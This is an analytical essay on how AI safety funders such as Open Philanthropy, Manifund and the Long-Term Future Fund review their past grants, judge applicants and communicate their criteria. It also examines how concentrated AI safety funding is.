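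Two of the examples are forecasts of opinions. One gives an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant, and the other gives a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusts will think the work "very good". An investigator can make the first come true by continuing to like the grantee. The second tests whether the investigator can predict the expert's opinion. Such forecasts may be accurate for years without anyone learning whether the research was right.

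A commenter suggested sorting the predictions by whether they concerned outcomes in the world, changes inside the grantee organization or people's opinions. Prieto thought this would be impossible at that scale, so the number of predictions about final effects is unknown. Prieto also gave no separate score for AI governance. Only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, which is too few to test whether staff were too optimistic and provides little evidence about harmful grants. Staff logged predictions only for grants they had approved, so the data include nothing about good projects that the funder turned down.

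The predictions also had short time horizons for this kind of research. About half covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four or more. Longer forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but investigators chose what to predict and may have avoided the harder long-range questions. Another commenter proposed that a colleague who reads the write-up should choose the questions. Open Philanthropy was trying something similar in 2022, but Prieto warned that it would be hard to expand because colleagues would need a lot of confidential background and investigators had little time to provide it.

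Muehlhauser accepted most of these limits when he argued for the practice. He said the funder might never know whether its grant caused a success, but could at least check whether its predictions came true. This is useful discipline, and the practice continues. But the latest accuracy review mentioned on the funder's page about internal forecasts is from 2022, and it covers a period when the funder's AI work was much smaller.

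### Manifund's chosen regrants

Manifund has said more about particular grants than either of these funders. Soon after joining Manifund's staff, Richardson (2025) discussed six AI safety regrants in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and called the result low-confidence "hot takes". Richardson asked whether each one had been a good use of regranting, meaning a quick grant to an early project that larger funders might miss.

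| Regrant | Amount | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, research on how AI models develop during training | $143,200 | Good fit: the group's first funding |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology | $37,000 | Good fit: a neglected subject |
| A survey of AI safety research in 2024 | $9,000 | Good fit: a small grant that attracted other donors |
| Epoch AI, a new test for AI models | $200,000 | Poor fit: little public information, and it might speed up AI |
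| Center for AI Safety, a publication on AI | $250,000 | Poor fit: the regrantor ran the organization |
| SaferAI, research on AI risk management | $100,000 | Poor fit: perhaps growing too fast |

The three poor fits received $550,000, almost three times as much as the three good ones. Manifund's money may still have been well spent. An editor's note says that some of these organizations deserve much more funding, and Richardson liked the first articles in the Center for AI Safety's new publication. But the publication was too new to judge. The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, objected that it was only a couple of weeks old and that one of his earlier grants would have been a better example.

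Richardson also admitted weaknesses in the grants that Manifund liked. The survey of AI safety research received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's edition, and the planned version for policymakers never appeared. One of the survey's two regrantors was less enthusiastic about the grant than Richardson. Timaeus would probably have found other money. Donors can learn from Richardson's criticism, and most funders publish far less criticism of named grants. But an employee chose the six examples, so they cannot show how the rest of the program did.

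Joel Becker, one of the regrantors, reviewed his own eight grants, worth $51,000, in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect his main advantage to be finding good opportunities through his wide professional network. Only one grant came from asking people in it for recommendations. He still felt good about his choices, partly because most of the projects later received significant funding from others and fellow regrantors deferred to his reasoning. Both are signs that other people in the field agreed with him.

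Becker named ChinaTalk, his largest grant, as the exception that had not attracted much money. Manifund (2026) lists it among the program's greatest successes and mentions later funding from Coefficient Giving and two other donors. Judged by later funding, the grant went from a disappointment to a success without anyone needing to find out whether ChinaTalk's reporting had improved a decision about AI.

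ChinaTalk's record is better evidence of its value than the funding it received. It covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before the company's success surprised most Western observers in January 2025, which gave readers an early chance to learn something important and true. Its newsletter also grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000. Neither Richardson nor Manifund says whether officials made better decisions because of it.

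Manifund's 2026 appeal for donations lists six successes, of which ChinaTalk is the closest to AI strategy research. The others are mostly technical, and some have results that outsiders can check. For example, engineers at two leading AI companies use tools from Neuronpedia, which began with a $2,500 grant, and researchers use a test of hazardous knowledge that a $190,000 grant helped create. Strategy research rarely leaves such clear evidence, so a list of mostly technical successes is a poor guide to how well regrantors choose strategy projects.

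That gap will matter more in future. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that the largest recipient in the 2025 funding cycle was Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Five regrantors gave it $365,000 in February 2026. One of them, Ethan Perez, wrote that Forethought's work had opened up several new areas of research that he and some of his collaborators had not considered. A reviewer could follow up by asking what those researchers did differently and whether it worked.

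### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's strongest claim is about Timaeus. Four regrantors gave the project $143,200 in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 later that year. Coefficient Giving granted it about $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced it was merging into a new organization, Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

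Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the early donations would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the new grant and compares that with everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

credit to Timaeus: 20% × $160 million = $32 million

growth: $32 million / $599,700 ≈ 53

value of the regrants: $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

Manifund had spent $5.2 million on regranting in total, so it concludes that this one grant more than paid for the whole program.

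The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Manifund considered 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving and does not mention Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs.

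| Credit given to Timaeus | Value if Resolution gets $108 million | Value if it gets $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.6 million | $3.8 million |
| 20% | $5.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 50% | $12.9 million | $19.1 million |

If we assume 20% credit and count only the certain money, the stake is worth slightly less than the regranting program cost. If we count the full grant, the program breaks even if Timaeus gets about 14% of the credit.

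Manifund also left out dilution, the reduction in earlier investors' stakes each time a startup sells new shares. It assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year. If that share had been 20%, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have shrunk an early stake to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original size. The $7.6 million would then be $3.9 million, less than the cost of the program.

More careful accounting would not fix the deeper problem that a grant is a cost, so its size doesn't show how valuable the research is. Investors pay more for a startup's shares when they expect larger profits, and they eventually learn whether the profits arrived. Coefficient Giving paid for research whose value nobody knows yet. If Resolution could do the same research for $80 million, Manifund's method would value the early grant at half as much, even though funders would have spent less for the same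 result.

The method also doesn't distinguish grants that helped from grants that did harm. OpenAI raised many billions of dollars after Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017, so by this measure the grant would be among the most successful in the history of AI safety, even though people still dispute whether it made the world safer.

The calculation does measure how early the regrantors spotted a team that a much larger funder would later support. Spotting such teams early is a skill that can help good projects start sooner. Evan Hubinger, who made the largest of the four grants, had mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, and knew things about him that a distant funder would not. Hoogland said the money let the team start months earlier. But if Timaeus would have found other funding anyway, as Richardson thought likely, the regrants were responsible for the earlier start and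 some financial security, but not for the whole organization.

### Why later funding is not an independent check

Hoogland's account suggests that Coefficient Giving's decision was not independent of the regrantors' decision, which makes it weaker evidence of good judgment. Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons, and he was "pretty sure it played a significant role in us securing later funding". Manifund (2025) also thinks that early comments from Hubinger and Ryan Kidd probably helped Timaeus win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and presents this as an advantage of regranting. This helps the grantee, but it also means that the first grant helped produce the evidence Manifund now uses to judge that grant.

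The four regrantors were not independent of one another either. Manifund reports that two of them, Kidd and Rachel Weinberg, added money because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. Coefficient Giving had also supported Timaeus before the merger, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists an earlier grant of $1,557,000 to Timaeus. Hubinger's opinion in 2023 may therefore explain much of why Timaeus has so many funders, though each funder could also see the papers Timaeus had published by the time of that funder's decision.

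A regrantor's endorsement can help a project win later funding, which makes the regrantor look better at choosing projects. Suppose a large funder would support 20% of early projects without an endorsement and 40% of those that a respected regrantor has publicly backed. If that regrantor chose ten projects at random, about four would win large grants, compared with about two of ten projects that nobody endorsed. Judged by later funding, the regrantor would look twice as good as chance without having any skill.

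Rewarding regrantors for later funding would make this worse. One commenter on Manifund's calculation proposed that a large funder that supports a project should repay the small funder who came first. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects "especially if" they expected Coefficient Giving to do so. Lightcone Commons similarly rewards grantors for predicting what its evaluators will like. Manifund has long been interested in paying donors for early successes, but its small-scale tests of the idea did not work out, according to its post *What happened to impact markets?*

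None of this shows whether Timaeus's research made AI safer. *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a draft by Richardson (2025), concludes that the group had shown its research program to be worthwhile, based on its papers, its talks at three leading AI companies, and endorsements from two respected researchers. Richardson had earlier admitted to being poorly placed to judge the program's chances. Experiments may eventually give better evidence of whether technical work like this improves safety, but a strategy project with the same endorsements and grants might never be tested that way.

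### What a list of successes can prove

In the 2026 appeal, Manifund argues that a handful of successes is enough to show that a program of hits-based giving is worthwhile. A hundred failures would not matter if one grant did more good than the whole program cost and none of the failures did serious harm. But reviewers would need a sound estimate of how much good that grant did, which the Timaeus calculation does not provide. They would also need to look for harm. Richardson feared that the $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI might raise the risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI, and the appeal does not mention that grant.

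A list of successes is even weaker evidence that regrantors choose well. Manifund asked an AI model to rank its past regrants, then featured the top five and the eighth. These six received about $740,000, or 14% of the $5.1 million the program had given to 201 projects. Suppose 3% of all the projects seeking money would have become impressive successes if funded. Choosing 201 at random would then have produced about six. If the true rate was only 1%, the chance of getting six or more at random would have been under 2%, and the regrantors would deserve a lot of credit. The list would look the same in both cases, and only information about the projects they did not choose could show which is true.

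Choosing failures distorts a review just as badly. The critic who featured the video game could have picked an LTFF grant to Robert Miles instead and reached a favorable conclusion. Annual reports that consist mainly of highlights, as Berger's did in 2025, have the same weakness, because a large funder will have some impressive grantees even if its judgment is ordinary.

### How to review grants properly

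A better review would begin with a random sample of everything the funder supported in a given period. Strategy projects should have their own sample so that technical ones do not crowd them out. Manifund's public index makes this kind of sampling possible. Reviewers would have to ask grantees for unpublished work, since Sempere found that an internet search misses some of it. The progress reports that the LTFF required every six months would be a useful start. Commenters on *Review of Past Grants* suggested sending every grantee a short form and auditing a random selection of the answers to encourage honesty.

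The judges should come from outside the funder and not know its verdict. They would see the research, but not the size of the grant, the investigator's forecasts or who else later gave money. Reviewers would need to remove the acknowledgments, where authors thank their funders. In a field this small, judges will recognize some of the work anyway. They should say which projects they recognized, so that the reviewers can check whether those projects received higher ratings.

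Rejected applicants are the most informative group to include in a review, and the hardest. Simply comparing them with funded applicants would be unfair, because the grants gave funded applicants more time to produce something. To learn whether the funder chose well, reviewers could compare its grantees with applicants it rejected but another funder supported, since both groups would have had money to do the work. To learn what the money achieved, they could compare applicants just above and just below the funding line, as in the Dutch study of early-career scientists, or compare the winners and losers of a funding lottery.

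Judges of strategy research should assess separately whether the work was correct, whether anyone used it and whether its use did good. They will disagree most about the last, so the funder should recruit judges who differ on questions such as whether tighter regulation reduces risk, and publish each side's ratings. The funder has good evidence that it chooses well if both sides rate its choices above the comparison group, but if only the side that shares its outlook does, the ratings may reflect little more than agreement with the funder.

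Such a review would need more cases than Sempere's had. Suppose the finished work from good and ordinary choices differs in quality by half a standard deviation. With perfectly reliable ratings, the review would need about 63 projects in each group to detect this difference with 80% probability. If the average of the judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.5, as at two of the Norwegian science funders, it would need about 125 per group.

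Three judges spending four hours on each of 250 projects would need 3,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $300,000, or about 6% of what Manifund's regrantors have given away. One commenter on *Review of Past Grants* thought it reasonable to spend 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation, so the review would be affordable but expensive, and small funders would do better to share the cost. For Coefficient Giving, it would cost about 0.03% of the more than $1 billion it expects to commit this year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Finding 125 strategy grants old enough to judge may be harder than paying for the review.

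Before anyone knows the results, the funder should also promise to publish them. Otherwise it can dismiss a disappointing review as badly done, and outsiders can't tell whether it was. Sempere's concern for individual researchers need not prevent publication, because the funder can release totals for the whole sample and name only the grantees who agree.

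## Complaints from applicants and donors, and the dispute over written criteria

Rejected applicants usually learn even less about a funder's reasoning than the readers of a grant review do. The Center for AI Policy, a small organization that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, is an unusually well-documented example. In June 2025, when the center could no longer pay its staff and had stopped work, its director published the replies from five funders.

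### Five refusals

| Funder | What it told the center |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Good policy ideas, but doubts about the center's political skill, and too little counterfactual impact to meet an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups |
| Longview Philanthropy | Good work, but there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than Longview's donors could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | A standard rejection, with no feedback because of the number of applications |
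| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Short comments from recommenders, one of whom had mostly relied on the opinions of people in Washington |
| Macroscopic Ventures | It had consulted some of its advisers and decided against a grant |

None of the five gave the center a score or an estimate of its impact. The director wanted to know how many bills the center should have been able to amend for $2 million, how many meetings it should have had with congressional officials, and how much press coverage it should have won. He wrote that if he had had those targets in 2023, he might have changed the center's work to meet them or turned the money down.

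Open Philanthropy gave the most informative reply. It explained that donations to lobbying groups get less favorable tax treatment, which makes donors scarce. But the director could connect its reasons to at most three of the six criteria in its call for AI governance proposals, and he could not tell how much any of those criteria had mattered.

At least one major donor did say that it judged the center by estimating how much good its laws would do and how close they had come to passing. The director objected that this method should have favored the center, because its bills were less likely to pass than other groups' bills but would do much more good. Suppose the center raised the chance of passing a law worth 1,000 units of benefit by one percentage point, while another group raised the chance of passing a law worth 50 units by ten points. The center's work would be worth 10 units and the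 other group's 5. If the center had added only a quarter of a point, its work would be worth 2.5 units and the ranking would reverse. Nobody can measure such small changes in a bill's chances, so the donor and the director could agree on the method and still reach opposite conclusions.

The replies are good evidence that an applicant for a large grant could not find out what standard it had to meet. They do not show that the funders had no reasons, which they may have kept private, or that the center deserved the money. Its director was defending his own organization. Commenters suggested that donors had lost confidence when a co-founder left in 2024, or that the center had done too little to publicize its work. He agreed that donors had given the departure too much weight, but answered the second point by listing a weekly newsletter with 1,400 subscribers, a detailed annual report and regular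 public events.

The case also concerns lobbying more than research. The director believed that funders favored research because so many grantmakers used to be researchers. If he was right, the same funders would have been more receptive to someone writing strategy papers. An earlier applicant for policy work described spending an hour of an LTFF interview on questions such as whether all policy work was a waste of time. A person familiar with AI policy grants broadly disagreed with that applicant's complaint.

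Research groups have had trouble getting feedback too. Apart Research, an AI safety group, said it had been somewhat unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed chances to respond to the funder's doubts.

### The grantmakers' experience

The director also checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the staff who made AI safety grants at the five funders. He found nobody who had evaluated grants for a foundation outside effective altruism. A few had worked for other charities, including one who had spent a decade as a chief development officer, a job that mainly involves raising money. Longview employed a former grantmaker from the Carnegie Corporation, but he worked on nuclear security.

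People leave things off their profiles, so the count could be slightly wrong. But the director sent a draft to all five funders a week before publication and said none of their corrections changed his main point.

It is less clear that outside experience would have led to better choices. The director had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the Pacific region of the US. A rehousing program could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the results.

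These competitions worked because officials could count apartments and insured clients. The director himself argued that AI governance funders cannot learn much by trial and error because they get so little feedback. An experienced grantmaker from a health foundation would face the same lack of feedback, but could still improve how a funder checks budgets, sets deadlines and explains its decisions. In another discussion of the shortage of AI safety grantmakers, one commenter argued that teaching experienced grantmakers about AI would be faster than training new ones.

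### The case for published scores

The director wanted each funder to publish its criteria, how many points each was worth and what an applicant had to do to earn them, and then to score every application. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they wrote down why, so the objection that a formula can't replace judgment doesn't address much of his proposal.

His best argument was that people can criticize a written rule. He pointed to Ability Central, a foundation for people with disabilities, which gave applicants five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that their project was needed. He thought this was a mistake, and he could say so because the foundation had published its weights. If its staff had applied the same preference without writing it down, outsiders could not have known.

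He also argued that the cost was small. Foundations typically spend 11% to 15% of their budgets on administration. If a funder that gives away $100 million a year put a twentieth of its administrative spending into designing and explaining its criteria, it would have $550,000 to $750,000 a year for that work, enough for a couple of full-time staff.

An LTFF manager replied that no functional fund had formal grantmaking criteria. The director's examples of foundations with scoring rubrics show that this was at least an exaggeration. The manager's better objection was that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. If everyone scored applications by the same rules, the managers' errors would probably become more alike, and the fund would gain less from having several of them.

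The director answered that each manager could publish separate criteria. This would preserve the differences and would be more useful than the existing arrangement, in which applicants had to search years of forum comments for the managers' opinions. Applicants would still not know which manager would read their proposal.

Lack of time was an obstacle at LTFF. One manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. At 1,800 working hours a year per full-time position, that is about 11 hours per grant, and those hours also had to cover rejected applications. This left enough time for a short scoring sheet, but not for a detailed letter to every applicant.

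Funders disagree more fundamentally about whether they can estimate impact at all. Another LTFF manager once suggested comparing projects by *microdooms*. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points averts 100. By 2025, this manager had concluded that such estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guess.

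The director thought that even a rough estimate was better than none, as long as grantmakers were honest about the uncertainty. That is reasonable when they are unsure whether a project averts 10 microdooms or 1,000. An estimate is much less useful when they are unsure whether the project does good or harm, because a small change in opinion can reverse the conclusion. Grantmakers can still use it to see which opinion matters.

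He added that funders who could not estimate a project's impact even to within a factor of ten should stop choosing between individual projects and support every plausible one in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. But funders would need the same kind of estimate to know which category was most effective.

### One strategy paper, two reviewers

The imaginary study from earlier is about whether countries with large data centers should make operators report the biggest AI training runs. Two reviewers score the proposal using a sample rubric with a pass mark of 65.

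| Criterion | Maximum | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author has finished similar work | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Former colleagues endorse the author | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Others could check the method and find mistakes | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| An identified official must decide this soon | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| The budget suits the work | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| The policy would make a catastrophe less likely | 30 | 25 | 2 |
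| **Total** | **100** | **82** | **58** |

Without the rubric, the funder would know only that one reviewer wanted to make the grant and the other did not. Their scores differ by 24 points, and 23 of those come from a single question. The reviewers can spend their meeting on that question, and the applicant can learn that nobody doubted the author's competence. These benefits are substantial and take perhaps an hour's extra work.

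The average score of 70 is enough to pass, but it does not show which reviewer is right. The second reviewer gave the policy two points because it might drive developers to countries with weaker rules. If that is correct, the author's ability and access to officials should count against the grant, because they make a harmful policy more likely to be adopted. A rubric that adds up points would still count them in the grant's favor.

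The funder could instead multiply the chance of success by the value of the outcome. Suppose two reviewers agree that the paper has a 20% chance of changing the law, but the first thinks the law would do 100 units of good and the second thinks it would do 100 units of harm. Their estimates are then +20 and −20, which average to zero, so the proposal no longer looks like a comfortable pass.

The funder could also drop the disputed question. The reviewers would then agree almost perfectly, with 57 and 56 points out of 70, but their scores would no longer measure whether the research is likely to reduce the risk. A funder that judged its rubric by how well reviewers agreed could easily make this mistake.

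Numbers can also make a subjective question look objective. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post from July 2026, quotes questions about applicants, including how competent they are and how strongly people they have worked with endorse them. Giving endorsements ten points makes their weight clear but doesn't make them more reliable. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health also score applications against written criteria, and the experiment described earlier still found no agreement among them.

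### When applicants work toward the score

A grantmaker who talked to the center's director worried about *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target. If a funder rewards advocates for meeting with Congress, the advocates can arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff.

The director's solution was to score the quality of the meetings too, and to keep adding criteria until they captured what the funder wanted. He compared this to restaurant inspections, where owners know that inspectors will look for clean dishes and fresh food, and the easiest way to pass is to have both.

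Funders can write checkable criteria for some parts of a strategy grant. Suppose each briefing earns two points, up to a limit of 20. An author who has given three briefings at ministers' request gets six points, while one who has arranged ten with interns gets 20. If the funder counts only briefings that senior officials requested, the first author scores higher. The funder can check this by phoning the officials, and an author who tries to win such requests will probably write more useful papers.

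The comparison doesn't support the paper's main conclusion. Restaurant inspectors have good evidence that dirty kitchens make people ill, but funders have no comparable evidence about which features of a strategy paper go with a lower risk of catastrophe. Adding criteria therefore won't necessarily make the score a better measure of what the funder cares about. If a funder rewarded applicants for discussing how their policy might backfire, they would add a page on the subject whether or not they had thought hard about it.

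He also thought that few applicants would game a five-page rubric for a $1 million grant. That may be true of an established organization with other sources of income, but for an independent researcher, a $200,000 grant can be two years' salary. Keeping the criteria secret doesn't remove the incentive, because applicants will try to guess what the grantmaker likes, and those who know the grantmaker socially will guess best. Publishing the checkable criteria would at least give newcomers the same information.

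### Donors who cannot tell

Some donors are as confused as the applicants. Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, found that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 were "earning to give", which means working in a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies.

A sample of 22 people is only a rough guide to what other donors think. Even if they had been chosen at random from all such donors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 77%. The figures for AI company employees are too small to show whether inside knowledge makes a difference.

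Future Matters attributed the problem to how hard the work is for outsiders to interpret. It has a stake in that explanation because it provides strategy and communications services to nonprofits, and its more than 90 clients include AI governance groups, according to On Think Tanks' *Future Matters*.

Better communication would help donors who don't know whether anyone uses the research, but it would do much less for those who know that a government adopted a proposal and doubt that the proposal was wise. Even veterans of the field disagree about such questions, so some of the 13 donors may have been right to be unsure.

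The center's director suggested that medium-sized donors who distrust the large funders hire their own analyst. He put the cost at about $50,000 for one round of grants and thought it could start to make sense with a total budget of $100,000, if the analyst found projects that did twice as much good. A donor with that budget would only break even, because half the money would go to the analyst. With $500,000, the same analyst would increase the good done by 80%, provided the donor could tell that the new choices were twice as good.

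### Milestones with probabilities

In 2026, an adviser to major donors made a cheaper proposal, blaming donors for not asking grantees the right questions. It says the donor and grantee should agree in writing on a handful of milestones before the donor sends any money. The grantee would estimate the probability of reaching each milestone, and once a year both would record what happened, including the failures. The adviser's firm sells help with such plans, and the proposal recommends professional help for most donors who give more than $1 million a year.

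One of the firm's plans was for a climate advocacy group in 2025. The group gave itself a 60% chance of protecting tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear energy until at least 2029, and a 25% chance of defending certain funds at the US Department of Energy. It estimated a 65% chance of a bipartisan bill in the current Congress to speed up permits for energy projects. The group could instead have promised 50 meetings with lawmakers, which would have been much easier to deliver.

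With probabilities attached, a fundraiser who describes five exciting victories has to admit how unlikely each one is, and a group that offers only milestones with a 95% chance of success invites questions about whether it is aiming high enough. Fixing the list in advance also prevents grantees from reporting only what went well. The adviser described a project whose team boasted of making 20 policy recommendations and admitted only when pressed that four had been even partly implemented.

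A funder needs many milestones to find out whether a grantee's probabilities are accurate. Suppose events that a grantee rates at 60% happen 40% of the time. The funder would need about 37 such milestones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the same kind of test as for grantmakers' hit rates. A plan with five milestones a year would take more than seven years to produce that many. Political milestones also tend to succeed or fail together, because one election can sink several bills, so the funder would need even more. For a single grant, the main benefit of stating probabilities is that both sides have to be clear about what they expect.

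Others questioned the estimate that a grantee would need only half a day for all this. A commenter who had done such work at a charity said it usually took longer, even for one funder, and became extremely time-consuming when several funders each wanted different milestones. The adviser answered that funders should share one set of milestones, and that reporting on the climate plan would take under ten minutes.

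Milestones suit AI governance work best when success leaves a written record. The data center study, for example, might include a forecast that there is a 25% chance a bill will adopt the study's definition of a reportable training run within two years. Anyone can later compare the two texts and ask the bill's drafters where they found the wording.

Signs of access are less reliable. The adviser recalled an organization proudly reporting that someone it had placed in government had written a memo for the National Security Council on an AI safety decision. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite of what it recommended.

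The research group Forethought shows both the use and the limit of this method. Forethought says that its work on how a small group might use AI to seize power has led it to advise staff at AI companies, and that its researchers have contributed to the International AI Safety Report. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it says it wants to ensure more systematically that its research leads to action. It could therefore give a probability that two AI companies will adopt a particular safeguard against such a takeover by the end of next year, and a donor could later check whether they did.

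The donor could not check whether the danger was as great as Forethought believed or whether that safeguard was the best response. An author can make testable predictions about some parts of a strategic argument, such as what a reporting rule will cost operators or whether developers will move abroad within three years. But no one could ever score the claim that the rule makes a catastrophe less likely. The adviser acknowledged a similar limit, writing that no monitoring plan would settle a reasonable disagreement about whether slowing AI down is good.

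### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubted that milestones could measure political work even where the goal is clear. In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, they compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions. Both campaigns were large and well funded, and had taken many years to develop. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck.

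They also argued that early victories can mislead. A modest law may let politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, and a win in one state may alert opponents everywhere else. Even a major law can be undone bit by bit, as the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was. A tactic that worked once may fail the next time because opponents learn to counter it. They therefore saw a detailed plan as at best a loose guide and thought a group's ability to change its plan mattered more.

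In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a 2023 interview, Teles compared political success to a game of Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. The advocate spins the cylinder every day and must have a bullet ready when the right moment comes. If the comparison is taken literally and only one chamber wins, a perfectly prepared group would have about a 9% chance of success in five years. A funder that supported 100 such groups and renewed only the winners would keep about nine and drop the other 91, which were just as good.

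Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to judge all their grants together, over as long a period as possible, and to evaluate organizations rather than particular campaigns. They said evaluators should ask whether an organization attracts talented people, gathers good information, adapts when its tactics stop working and has influence with others in its field. They called this kind of evaluation a craft that depends on trained judgment, and wrote that the evaluator matters more than the formal method.

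This is close to the opposite of what the center's director wanted, although he too would let judgment overrule the score. It resembles what AI strategy funders already do when they support people they trust. But Teles and Schmitt thought an evaluator needed deep knowledge of the politics and close contact with the people involved. Neither the LTFF manager who said he knew too little about the center to have a strong view nor the recommender who relied on people in Washington met that standard.

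Teles and Schmitt's proposal has its own weakness, because politics as they describe it provides little of the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein say reliable intuition requires. If luck decides most campaigns, an evaluator can spend decades in Washington without learning which groups deserved to win. Teles and Schmitt wrote that events had vindicated conservative foundations that trusted their staff's judgment, but they did not compare those foundations with funders that used other methods.

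Teles and Schmitt acknowledged the problems with relying on reputation. Competitors may judge one another too harshly, friends may be too generous, and few people will be candid with an outside consultant. Teles and Schmitt still believed that people in a policy field generally know whose work is good and whom officials take seriously. They may be right about influence, which they said is what funders of advocacy are really paying for. But in AI strategy, an organization can be influential because others in the field share its mistakes.

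Professional evaluators agreed with much of this, but replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that randomized trials were not the only method. They ask clients to spell out how they expect change to happen, then return later to find out which assumptions were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, also published in the Review, offers funders a framework of nine conditions for a campaign, including effective champions and favorable timing, as an aid to expert judgment. Both approaches help a funder notice what it has overlooked, though neither measures the final effect.

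Teles thought organizations should measure things that help them improve, but worried that donors who saw the numbers would turn them into an audit. Milestones carry this risk, since a group that expects to lose its grant for missing them will choose safe ones. A donor can reduce the risk by promising not to end a grant merely because the group missed an ambitious milestone that it had honestly given a 20% chance of reaching.

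Teles and Schmitt's most practical observation for strategy research is that staff at many conservative foundations spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote. A funder who reads an author's last six papers can check whether the factual claims have held up and whether the author admits mistakes and answers the best objections. At four hours a paper, this would take 24 hours, more than twice the time LTFF had for an average grant.

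## Whether funders that arrived since 2023 judge independently

If several funders judge the same work independently, no single funder has to read everything. This has become more plausible since 2023 because many new funders of AI safety work have appeared, and a strategy researcher rejected by one can apply to others. But if the new funders rely on the same donors, advisers and opinions as the older ones, the researcher will probably get the same answer.

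### How concentrated the money is

The table gives estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in millions of dollars, as they stood on November 1.

| Funder | Began | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Strategy or governance research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Before 2023 | 409 | 1,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 | 0 | 250 | No list of AI safety grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2018 | 60 | 200 | Yes |
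| Macroscopic Ventures | 2019 | 30 | 100 | Yes |
| Astralis Foundation | Recent, year unclear | Unknown | 100 | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 2019 | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 2026 | 0 | 45 | Eligible, but no list of grants yet |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 2023 | 15 | 40 | Unclear |
| Schmidt Sciences | First AI safety awards in 2025 | 10 | 20 | No, technical research |
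| BlueDot Impact | Grants at scale from 2026 | 0 | 11 | Mostly career changes and small projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 2026 | Unknown | 10 | Eligible |
| Manifund | 2023 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | 2026, replacing the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 1 | 4 | Eligible, but no list of grants yet |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 54% in 2026. Economists often describe concentration by an effective number, which here is the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated:

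effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

Ten equal funders would each have a share of 0.1, so the effective number would be 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10. For the funders in the table, the effective number is 1.85 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. The list has 13 names, but its money in 2026 is about as concentrated as it would be with three equal funders.

Funders that started making AI safety grants in 2023 or later account for roughly a quarter of the 2026 total, if we count Astralis among them. About half of that is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is one of the least certain figures. In June, the foundation was still finalizing its first $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", its program on risks from AI. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the effective number of funders would be 2.4.

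Other figures are uncertain too. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Coefficient's 2025 figure is the sum of public grants from two of its funds, one of which isn't limited to AI. Counting only the AI fund would lower Coefficient's share to 67%, while counting grants missing from its public database would raise it. Astralis gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025, but the table has no 2025 figure for it. Some money is also counted twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants.

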